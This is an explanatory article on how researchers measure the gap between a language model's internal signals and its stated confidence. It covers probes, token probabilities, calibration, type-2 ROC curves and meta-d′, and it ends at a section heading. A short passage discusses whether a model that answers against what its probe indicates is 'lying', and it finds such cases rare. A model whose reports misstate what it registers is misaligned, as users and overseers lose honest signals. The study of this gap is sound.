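# Measuring the gap between what a language model registers internally and what it reports

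## Internal signals, reports and accuracy

A language model's report and its internal signals can both indicate whether its answer is right. The report is the answer itself, plus a confidence if someone asks for one. The internal signals are the numbers the model computes while producing that text. These signals often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does, and a growing literature tries to measure by how much. People who rely on a model need these measurements to decide which answers to check. The measurements also bear on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer.

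In the functional sense used in this research, a model "registers" a fact when its internal activations carry information about that fact. This implies nothing about awareness. Task accuracy is the main difficulty in measuring the gap between what a model registers and what it reports. A model that is good at a task also tends to look good at judging its own answers, and most standard scores do not separate the two abilities.

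### From text to token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation inside one as a running sum. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Layer after layer then adds something to that vector: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block works on what has arrived. The vector at one layer and one token is a hidden state. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state of the latest token by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. That yields one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Leaving out a rescaling step,

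$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, h^{(L)}\right)$$

where $h^{(L)}$ is the hidden state after the last of $L$ layers and $W_U$ is the matrix. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one; sampling draws at random, and a temperature setting controls how far the draw strays from the favorite. The model appends the token to the text and runs the whole computation again.

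*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.20 and "he" 0.02. Greedy decoding outputs "yes", which is wrong, and the reader doesn't see that "no" had a probability of 0.20.

In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) rank the hidden states, the token probabilities and the meanings of the output by how much information they carry. The model computes each from the one before, so a later stage can lose information but cannot gain any. It is therefore unsurprising that hidden states hold more information than the printed text. Researchers need to measure how much more, and whether any of it concerns the correctness of the answer.

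The usual tool for that is a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic idea: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher lets the model answer a few thousand questions, grades the answers, and saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token for each one. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ in

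$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and tests the result on fresh questions. The language model itself does not change. In the Sting example the probe reads the hidden state that follows the answer "yes" and gives that answer only a 0.1 chance of being correct. As Liu and colleagues caution, a probe that works does not show that the model makes any use of the property.

### Five ways to read a confidence

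A probe is one of five common channels, which differ in what they read and what access they need. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compares them.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. But these probabilities also depend on phrasing. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, and a model that splits its probability between them can get a low confidence score even when the only uncertainty is over how to write the answer.

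Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the phrasing problem. The researcher asks the same question, say, ten times with random sampling and checks how often the answers agree in meaning. A common version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. This method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Liang and colleagues show a small model whose sampled answers to a math question all give the same wrong answer, although its hidden state lies near a direction that they associate with uncertainty.

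In a third channel, the model checks itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability of "(A)", which they call P(True). P(True) tends to be near 50% when the prompt has no worked examples. Adding such examples improves it, and on short-answer tasks, so does first showing the model several of its own alternative answers.

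Verbalized confidence is the simplest to get, since the model writes a number or a phrase when asked, but it is rather fragile. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models from the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. If all three formats measured the same quantity, their rankings should match fairly well. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in about a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass when allowed to.

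Verbalized confidence and sample agreement require only text. Token probabilities and P(True) require the model's output probabilities, or enough repeated samples to estimate them. A probe requires the model's weights and a set of graded answers, but trained probes gave the most reliable estimates across the eight open models that Mahaut and colleagues tested.

### Three gaps that people run together

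With this many channels, "the model knows more than it says" can mean several things. The three most common comparisons support quite different conclusions.

Some studies compare stated confidence with the token probabilities of the answer. Both come from the model's output, so a mismatch does not by itself reveal anything about hidden states. Which signal better separates correct from wrong answers can also depend on the text that precedes the answer when the token probabilities are computed, and some papers do not mention that text. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied only this preceding text. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation). Stated confidence averaged 0.70. The token score averaged 0.57 when a bare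 question preceded the answer and 0.76 when the prompt that had produced the answer did.

Other studies compare stated confidence with a probe's estimates, which comes closer to testing whether a model registers something and leaves it out of its report. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right only 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75, while the estimates of a probe on its hidden states stayed close to the observed frequencies. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC values 0.09 to 0.15 higher for probes than for stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning. The probe has an advantage in these comparisons because it was trained on graded answers to similar questions, while the model had no such practice at stating its confidence.

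Comparisons between a model's stated answer and a probe attract the most dramatic language. In the Sting case, the model answers "yes" and the probe marks "yes" as wrong, and earlier researchers had likened such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues checked how often that description fits, using two models from 2019 and 2021 and three sets of factual questions. The probes were more accurate overall, by less than a percentage point on one dataset for the newer model and by 20 points on another. But most mismatches came from questions where the model or the probe was unsure. Cases in which both were confident and contradicted each other were rare on two of the datasets. They were more common on the third, where the probe also made many errors. When the team fine-tuned the older model on correct question-and-answer pairs, its direct answers beat the original model's probe on two of the three datasets,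 so part of the probe's lead came from training. Both models are old, and the proportions can't be assumed to hold for current systems. It remains true, however, that a model can give an answer the wrong level of confidence without registering that another answer is right.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

The vocabulary for judging a confidence signal comes from psychology. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, trace the use of confidence ratings back to Peirce and Jastrow in 1885. By 1911 the psychologist Henmon had concluded that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". In 1959, Clarke and colleagues distinguished two kinds of task. In a type-1 task, the subject judges something about the world, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. In a type-2 task, the subject judges whether that answer was correct, usually by giving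 a confidence rating.

Two properties of type-2 judgments are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% should be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between accuracy and confidence:

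$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. Zero is perfect.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) imagines two models that show how much the two properties can differ. The error and AUROC figures below follow from that description.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on right answers | 90% | 95% |
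| Confidence on wrong answers | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can't use that confidence to decide which answers to trust. Relabeling can't fix this. Model B is overconfident, but the answers it marks 95% are all correct and those it marks 60% are all wrong, so a user can discard the wrong ones. Relabeling its 95% as 100% and its 60% as 0% brings its calibration error to zero.

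Real models can come close to Model A. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Verbalized confidence, after calibration, had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among samples. Its error was lower because it stayed near the overall success rate. Sample agreement scored twice as high on resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence.

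### Why accuracy gets in the way

Model A and Model B also differ in accuracy, which alone can distort a comparison. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which a model attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer and has accuracy $a$. If the model is overconfident, its calibration error is $q - a$. Two models that always give 95% confidence therefore have calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.05 if their accuracies are 70% and 90%. Among other controls for this effect, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. The model with the better raw score often came out worse.

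Switching to a measure of sensitivity does not remove the problem. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a subject who guesses at random on a two-choice task. The subject is right only by chance and has no information that could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so sensitivity has to be zero however good the subject is at introspection. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, make the general point that a model's performance on the type-1 task determines how much information is available for the confidence judgment that follows.

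Suppose a model answers two-choice questions. On half of them it has no evidence and guesses. On the other half it has evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. It reports its confidence as exactly 50% or 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy is 60%, and the AUROC of its confidence is 0.60. If the evidence on the second half instead points to the right answer 95% of the time, and the model reports that chance exactly, accuracy rises to 72.5% and AUROC to 0.78. AUROC rises because the model has better evidence, although it is no better at judging its own answers.

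To compare models, researchers therefore want to measure metacognitive efficiency, which is metacognitive sensitivity relative to what the model's performance on the type-1 task would allow. Both models in the example use all the evidence they have, so both should score as fully efficient. The psychologist Nelson called for a measure of this kind in 1984. The best-known attempt to supply one is meta-d′, which expresses the quality of confidence ratings in the same units as task performance.

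The accuracy problem is milder when the comparison stays within one model. If a probe and the model's stated confidence are both applied to the same answers, the proportion of correct answers is the same for both, so it cannot explain a difference between them. The problem returns when someone compares the size of that difference across two models or two tasks.

Serious work on these questions in language models began in 2022 with Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Besides studying P(True), they trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The models could partly do this. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions of the kind it had trained on, but only 0.61 on an unfamiliar task, guessing the last word of a passage. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that the model may have learned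 which questions are hard for anyone, rather than which ones it can answer itself, a possibility that later work has had to address.

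## The type-2 ROC curve

The AUROC figures quoted so far are areas under a curve called the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic). A user who accepts only answers above some confidence threshold will accept a share of the model's correct answers and a share of its wrong ones. The curve plots the first share against the second for every threshold.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and marks each answer as high, medium or low confidence.

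| | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36 | 18 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 16 | 16 | 40 |

At the strictest threshold, the user accepts only high-confidence answers. These include 36 of the 60 correct answers, so the type-2 hit rate is 0.6, and 8 of the 40 wrong answers, so the type-2 false-alarm rate is 0.2. If the user also accepts medium-confidence answers, the hit rate rises to 0.9 (54 of 60) and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.6 (24 of 40).

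With false alarms on the horizontal axis, these thresholds give the points (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9). Accepting nothing gives (0, 0) and accepting everything gives (1, 1). A scale with $H$ ratings yields $H-1$ points between those corners, as Maniscalco and Lau (2014) explain in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. Straight lines between the points divide the area underneath into three strips:

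$$0.2\cdot\frac{0+0.6}{2}+0.4\cdot\frac{0.6+0.9}{2}+0.4\cdot\frac{0.9+1}{2}=0.06+0.30+0.38=0.74$$

If performance is at chance, every point on the curve lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and the area under the curve is 0.5. If separation is perfect, the curve passes through the top left corner and the area is 1.

Counting pairs, as in the earlier definition of AUROC, gives the same number. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,440 of them, and the two tie in 672. Counting each tie as half gives (1,440 + 336)/2,400 = 0.74.

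### When nearly every answer gets the same confidence

A straight line between two points on the curve represents accepting answers at random, which is what a user must do to accept only some of the medium-confidence answers. Ties therefore pull the area toward 0.5. Suppose the model had instead given 95% confidence to all 60 correct answers and 36 of the wrong ones, and 50% to the other four wrong ones. A 50% rating would then be a completely reliable sign of error, but 90% of the correct-wrong pairs would tie, so the area would be only 0.55.

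Small models behave much like this. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. The areas under the curve ran from 0.527 to 0.683, and Cacioli attributes whatever ranking the ratings provided to the 3–13% of them below that ceiling. Such ratings give little help to someone who wants to withhold the least reliable fifth of the answers, because only a few ratings are low and the rest are nearly the same.

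Larger models use a little more of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values. The most common value made up 36–68% of each model's answers, and the top three made up 78–92%. The reported areas under the curve are still fairly high, from 0.74 to 0.88.

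At least one of those areas is hard to reconcile with the other results. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all its answers, so its top rating carried almost no information about whether an answer was right. Even if its remaining ratings had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, a single table with these proportions would have an area of about 0.57, while Dai and Wang report 0.79. Their figures are averages over three datasets and need not describe any one table, but the datasets would have to differ enormously to explain the discrepancy, so the 0.79 is best treated with caution.

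### Two bell curves and a criterion

A low area under the curve can mean that the model judges its own answers badly, or that it had poor evidence about the questions. Telling these apart requires an account of how the answers arise. Signal detection theory provides one for two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean apply it to language models.

Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces a single number $x$, the evidence that it is positive. For a language model, a natural choice for $x$ is the score of the token "positive" minus the score of the token "negative". The values of $x$ follow a bell curve centered at $-d'/2$ for negative sentences and $+d'/2$ for positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the centers, $d'$, measures how well the evidence separates the two kinds of sentence. The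 model answers "positive" whenever $x$ exceeds a criterion $c$.

Write $\Phi(t)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Then

$$P(\text{"positive"}\mid\text{positive sentence})=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad P(\text{"positive"}\mid\text{negative sentence})=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)$$

These are the type-1 hit rate $h$ and the type-1 false-alarm rate $f$. They concern the sentences, whereas the type-2 rates concern the model's own right and wrong answers. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$, a researcher can recover both quantities from the observed rates:

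$$d'=z(h)-z(f),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(h)+z(f)\right]$$

A model that answers "positive" to 80% of the positive sentences and 20% of the negative ones has $d'=0.84+0.84=1.68$ and $c=0$. A second model, with rates of 90% and 34%, has almost the same $d'$, 1.69, but its $c$ is −0.43. The two models distinguish positive from negative sentences about equally well, but the second needs less evidence to answer "positive".

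### What an ideal observer would score

To model confidence, Maniscalco and Lau add more criteria on the same axis. The observer gives a "positive" answer high confidence if $x$ exceeds a second criterion $c_2$ that lies above $c$. This observer is ideal in the sense that its confidence rating uses the same evidence as its answer, with no information lost.

The type-2 rates then follow from the type-1 model. Consider only the occasions on which the model answers "positive". The answer is correct if the sentence was positive. So the type-2 hit rate is the share of the positive sentences' curve beyond $c_2$, divided by its share beyond $c$. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the same ratio for the negative sentences' curve:

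$$\mathrm{HR}_2=\frac{\Phi(d'/2-c_2)}{\Phi(d'/2-c)},\qquad \mathrm{FAR}_2=\frac{\Phi(-d'/2-c_2)}{\Phi(-d'/2-c)}$$

With $c=0$, $c_2=1$ and $d'=1.68$, the hit rate is 0.436/0.800 = 0.55 and the false-alarm rate is 0.033/0.200 = 0.16. The same rates hold for "negative" answers if their high-confidence criterion is at −1. Moving $c_2$ outward from $c$ traces the whole curve. The table compares this observer with one that has weaker evidence.

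| | $d'=1.68$ | $d'=1.18$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Type-2 hit rate, $c_2=1$ | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Type-2 false-alarm rate, $c_2=1$ | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Area under the full type-2 curve | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Both observers monitor themselves perfectly, so the whole difference of 0.07 between their areas comes from the evidence.

Task difficulty has a large effect on the type-2 area in people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined three datasets in which the difficulty of a two-choice task varied. The type-2 area rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest condition. There is little reason to think people become better at introspection when a task is made easier, for example by increasing a picture's contrast.

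The area also depends on the type-1 criterion $c$. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, computed the best type-2 curve that an observer with $d'=1$ could achieve at different criteria. With the criterion midway between the bell curves, the area is about 0.66. With the criterion so far to one side that the observer nearly always gives the same answer, the area rises to about 0.76, even though accuracy falls from 69% to 51%. A model that labels almost every sentence "negative" is right on the negative sentences and wrong on the positive ones, so separating its right answers from its wrong ones amounts to separating negative sentences from positive ones, and the type-2 curve nearly coincides with the type-1 curve.

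An observer can also reduce the area under its type-2 curve by using a different confidence standard for each of its two answers. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau, $d'$ is 2 and $c$ is 0. High-confidence criteria at −1 and 1 give a type-2 hit rate of 0.59 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14. With criteria at −1.5 and 0.76, the false-alarm rate is still 0.14, but the hit rate falls to 0.54. The evidence is the same in both cases, but in the second, "high confidence" means something different for each answer, and pooling the answers mixes the two meanings. Maniscalco and Lau leave open whether this counts as worse self-monitoring or as a quirk in the use of the scale, which is a matter of definition.

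### Is the area free of bias?

Researchers often call the type-2 area bias-free, as *The future of metacognition research* does. In principle this is right, because raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change the order of the answers. Correlating confidence with correctness is simpler but not bias-free. *How to measure metacognition* describes how the correlation shifts when a subject merely gives high ratings more often.

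Real scales have a limited number of ratings, so bias can still affect the area. If the ideal observer with $d'=1.68$ has only two ratings and its high-confidence criteria are very close to $c$, at −0.1 and 0.1, it rates 94% of its answers as high. The area is then 0.55, whereas a finer scale would give 0.76 for the same evidence. Rahnev found a milder effect in human data. Recoding people's ratings to raise average confidence increased the area by about half a standard deviation.

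A probe returns a continuous score, so its scores almost never tie, whereas a model's stated confidence may take only three values most of the time. This coarseness alone can produce part of the difference in AUROC between them. To estimate how much, a researcher could group the probe's scores into as many levels as the model uses, with the same number of answers in each, and recompute the area. Coarseness is still a defect in the report, since the user cannot see what the rounding removed, but rounding away good evidence is a different problem from drawing on the wrong evidence.

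Putting the type-2 rates into the formula for $d'$ gives a "type-2 $d'$" of $z(\mathrm{HR}_2)-z(\mathrm{FAR}_2)$, but this is not a valid substitute for the curve because the formula assumes bell curves. The evidence behind correct "positive" answers is a bell curve cut off at $c$, and the evidence behind wrong ones is the tail of another. Barrett and colleagues show that for an ideal observer with $d'=1$, type-2 $d'$ was 0.40 with one reasonable set of criteria and 0.95 with another. With extreme criteria it could be negative.

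### Straightening the curve

Applying $z$ to both axes makes the type-1 curve easier to read. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, then

$$z(h)=z(f)+d'$$

As the criterion moves, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1, and the line's height where $z(f)=0$ is $d'$. If the evidence from positive sentences instead has standard deviation $\sigma$, while that from negative sentences still has 1, the slope is $1/\sigma$. A slope of 0.8 means the evidence from positive sentences spreads 1.25 times as widely as the evidence from negative sentences.

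The distance between the curves now depends on which spread serves as the unit. A common solution is the index $d_a$, which divides the distance by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It equals $d'$ when they are the same. With slope $s$, the formula is

$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\times\;\text{height of the line at } z(f)=0$$

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the same plot to open questions, treating correct answers as signal and wrong answers as noise. The evidence is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. All three models in the study had a slope below 1, which means that this score varies more among correct answers than among wrong ones.

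There are two reasons to be careful with that reading. First, a curve built from right and wrong answers can have a slope below 1 even when the underlying evidence has equal spread. For example, the type-2 curve of the ideal observer with $d'=1.68$ has a slope of about 0.82 in $z$-coordinates between high-confidence criteria of 0.5 and 1, because cutting bell curves at $c$ changes their shape. Second, researchers often build type-1 curves from confidence ratings, which mixes the quality of the answers with the quality of the ratings. Maniscalco and Lau simulated observers whose evidence had unequal spread, and others whose evidence had equal spread but who monitored one of their two answers better than the other. A model of either kind of observer could fit data from the other kind. The slope therefore describes the ratings, and identifying what produced it takes further evidence.

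### Choosing which answers to withhold

The area is still the right measure for some purposes, such as deciding which of a model's answers to withhold or send to a person for checking. In that case the model and its accuracy are fixed, and the user only needs to rank its answers. In the worked table, 60% of all answers are correct. Withholding the 22 low-confidence answers leaves 78, of which 69% are correct. Withholding the medium-confidence ones too leaves 44, of which 82% are correct. It makes no difference whether the model labels its top answers "high", 95% or 40%, as long as the order is the same.

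For the same reason, the area does not measure calibration. A user who wants to treat "90%" as a 90% chance of being right, say to weigh the harm of acting on a wrong answer, has to check calibration separately. The area also doesn't show where a model would set its own threshold. A model told to pass when unsure might answer 44 of the 100 questions or 78, and the area would be 0.74 in both cases. Cacioli points out that a badly placed threshold can be fixed by moving it, while poor separation requires better evidence or a better way of reading it.

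Since the area averages over all thresholds, it can also hide poor performance at the strictest ones. A user who accepts only the most confident answers cares about the left end of the curve, where a few confident errors do the most harm. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that gave wrong answers high confidence more often than the models with 1.5 and 7 billion in the same family, which made its confidence less reliable at the strictest thresholds. For such a user, accuracy on the most confident tenth or quarter of answers is more informative than the area.

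The area is also a fair basis for comparing two confidence signals on the same answers from one model, once the researcher has dealt with ties. The area alone isn't enough to compare two models, because a model that gets 90% of the questions right without withholding any answers outperforms the 82% above, whatever its area. To find out which model is better at judging its own answers, the researcher has to remove the part of the area that comes from $d'$ and $c$. The usual method first uses the ideal-observer model in reverse to find the $d'$ that would have produced the confidence ratings. That value, meta-d′, still rises with task performance, so the researcher divides it by the language model's actual $d'$.

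## Meta-d′ and the correction for task performance

In 2012, Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′, the $d'$ at which an ideal observer would have given the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the subject's actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio, the usual index of metacognitive efficiency.

### Running the ideal observer backward

Suppose a language model labels 500 positive and 500 negative sentences and marks each label as high or low confidence.

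| | "Negative", high | "Negative", low | "Positive", low | "Positive", high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentences | 188 | 212 | 80 | 20 |
| Positive sentences | 20 | 80 | 212 | 188 |

The model is right 80% of the time and favors neither label, so $d'$ is 1.68 and $c$ is 0. It gave high confidence to 47% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same $d'$ that also gave high confidence to 20% of its wrong answers would have given it to 59% of its correct ones. With a $d'$ of 1.18, the observer would have matched the model's 47%. Meta-d′ is therefore 1.18, and the M-ratio is 1.18/1.68 = 0.70. The model's confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer that is right 72% of the time.

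When a model favors one label, the researcher also has to decide where to put the hypothetical observer's criterion, because the type-2 curve depends on $c$ as well as $d'$. Maniscalco and Lau keep the relative criterion, $c/d'$, at its observed value. If a subject has $d'=3$ and $c=1$, the positive curve is centered at 1.5, and the criterion lies two-thirds of the way from the midpoint to that center. For an observer with $d'=1$, the center is at 0.5, and keeping $c/d'$ the same puts the criterion at 0.33, again two-thirds of the way. Keeping $c$ itself at 1 would put the criterion twice as far out as the center, and the observer would label most positive sentences "negative".

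### The likelihood

With only two ratings and symmetrical counts, one value of $d'$ reproduces the data exactly. With more ratings, the observed curve has more points, and usually no ideal observer's curve passes through all of them, so the researcher picks the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

Write $m$ for meta-d′ and $c_m=m\,c/d'$ for the criterion that goes with it. A scale from 1 to $H$ needs criteria $k_2\le k_3\le\dots\le k_H$ above $c_m$ for the "positive" answers, with $k_1=c_m$ and $k_{H+1}=\infty$. An ideal observer that correctly answers "positive" gives rating $y$ with probability

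$$P(y\mid\text{positive sentence, "positive"})=\frac{\Phi(m/2-k_y)-\Phi(m/2-k_{y+1})}{\Phi(m/2-c_m)}$$

For wrong "positive" answers, $-m/2$ replaces $m/2$. The "negative" answers have mirror-image formulas and their own criteria below $c_m$. If $n(y,s,r)$ is the number of times the subject gave rating $y$ to response $r$ on stimulus $s$, the quantity to maximize is

$$\log L=\sum_{y,s,r} n(y,s,r)\,\log P(y\mid s,r)$$

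The fit holds the relative criterion $c/d'$ fixed and keeps the confidence criteria in order. It takes a table of $4H$ counts like the one above and returns $m$ and $2(H-1)$ confidence criteria. Each probability is conditional on the stimulus and the response, so the ratings are the only data being fitted. The subject's accuracy affects the result through the fixed value of $c/d'$ and through the final division by $d'$.

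In the example, a meta-d′ of 1.18 makes the counts about 140 times as probable as a meta-d′ of 1.68 does, with the best-fitting confidence criteria for each value. That is fairly strong evidence that the ratings fall short of ideal, but the estimate is rough. With these 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.16 for meta-d′ and 0.10 for the M-ratio, so a 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.5 to 0.9. Two models that scored 0.70 and 0.85 on a test like this could easily be equally efficient.

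### What values below 1 mean

A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers as well as an ideal observer's would at the same task performance. At 0, the ratings carry no information about correctness, and below 0, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *How to measure metacognition* describes a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the rating.

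A low ratio of meta-d′ to $d'$ can mean that the observer loses information before rating its confidence, or that its confidence criteria vary from trial to trial. These two faults cannot be distinguished using meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau call "descriptive but not explanatory". They simulated the loss of information with ten million trials of an observer with $d'=2$ that rates its confidence from a noisier copy of the evidence behind its answer. The added noise had the same standard deviation as the evidence, and meta-d′ was 1.07, a ratio of 0.53.

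The ratio can fall below 1 even when there is no loss. In their simulation of evidence with unequal spread, the observer rated its confidence from exactly the evidence it had used to answer, with no added noise. The standard analysis, which assumes equal spread, gave a $d'$ of 1.7 and a meta-d′ of 1.47, a ratio of 0.86. A language model's scores may not have equal spread either, so a small shortfall from 1 is weak evidence of bad self-monitoring.

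### How the ratio can exceed 1

People sometimes score above 1. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength* calls this "superefficiency" and describes it as not well understood. It can happen when people rate their confidence using evidence that they did not use to answer. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* suggests that this may occur when partly parallel streams of processing support the decision and the confidence.

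Suppose the model in the example labels a sentence, then makes a second, independent judgment of the same quality, and reports high confidence only if the two agree. It will give high confidence to 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a $d'$ of about 2.7 to match those rates, so the M-ratio is about 1.6. The ratio exceeds 1 because the first label used only half of the evidence and the rating used the other half. A language model that writes out reasoning between its answer and its rating could raise its M-ratio in a similar way. If a researcher compares it with a model that has to give both at once, the difference in M-ratio will partly reflect the first model's chance to reconsider.

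Barrett and colleagues examined cases where the confidence judgment uses an enhanced or degraded version of the evidence behind the answer. Meta-d′ mostly gave sensible results in these cases and stayed stable when the criteria changed, although it could become unstable in extreme cases.

A mixture of easy and hard questions also raises the M-ratio. Suppose an observer has a $d'$ of 3 on half the sentences and 0.5 on the other half, and rates its confidence by how far the evidence lies from its criterion. A researcher who pools the sentences will find a $d'$ of 1.45 and, depending on the confidence criterion, an M-ratio between about 1.05 and 1.1. The effect is larger if the observer can also tell which sentences are hard. Most benchmarks for language models mix difficulties in this way, so one model could get a higher M-ratio than another simply because the questions varied more in difficulty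 for it.

### Meta-d′ without the division

Some uses call for meta-d′ rather than the M-ratio. Maniscalco and Lau compare two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, although one has a $d'$ of 1 and the other a $d'$ of 2. As measured by meta-d′, their ratings separate right from wrong answers equally well. The first observer does this with much less evidence, so its M-ratio is 1, while the second's is only 0.5. The ratio suits a researcher who wants to know whether training improved self-monitoring, but a model with a high ratio still gives poor ratings if its evidence is poor.

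### Differences, separate answers and small samples

Researchers sometimes subtract instead of dividing. The difference, meta-d′ − $d'$, is usually called M-diff and is −0.50 in the running example. It avoids the extreme values that a ratio takes when $d'$ is close to zero, but it doesn't remove the effect of task performance. A model that assigns its ratings at random has a meta-d′ of 0 whatever its accuracy, so its M-diff is $-d'$, and it appears to get worse at self-monitoring as it gets better at the task. A model whose meta-d′ is always 70% of its $d'$ has an M-diff of −0.24 when $d'$ is 0.8 and −0.50 when $d'$ is 1.68. Another option is the logarithm of the M-ratio, which puts half and double the ideal value equally far from zero but is undefined for ratios of zero or less.

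Researchers can also fit meta-d′ separately to each answer. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with $d'=2$ whose confidence was noisy after one answer and noise-free after the other. The separate fits gave 0.78 and 2.00, a difference that a single meta-d′ would have hidden. A language model could plausibly behave like this, for instance if its confidence tracks its accuracy well when it answers "true" but poorly when it answers "false". However, the simulation with unequal spread and no extra noise also gave very different values for the two answers, 1.05 and 2.40. The higher value exceeds the $d'$ of 1.7 even though the observer received no further evidence after answering.

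Small samples cause a further problem. If a subject never gave the top rating to a wrong answer, one cell of the table is empty, and the usual remedy is to add a small number to every cell. With few answers, this can noticeably change the result. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) avoids this correction with a hierarchical Bayesian method that estimates all subjects together and treats their efficiencies as draws from a group distribution. A subject with little data gets an estimate close to the group average. The method also gives the uncertainty of the group's efficiency, which the standard fit does not.

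This works well when the subjects are thirty students and the question is about students in general. It's less obviously suitable for three language models from different companies. They are not a sample from any clear population, and pulling their estimates toward a common average shrinks the differences the researcher wants to measure. The method makes more sense for one model tested on many small tasks.

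### Seventeen measures on human data

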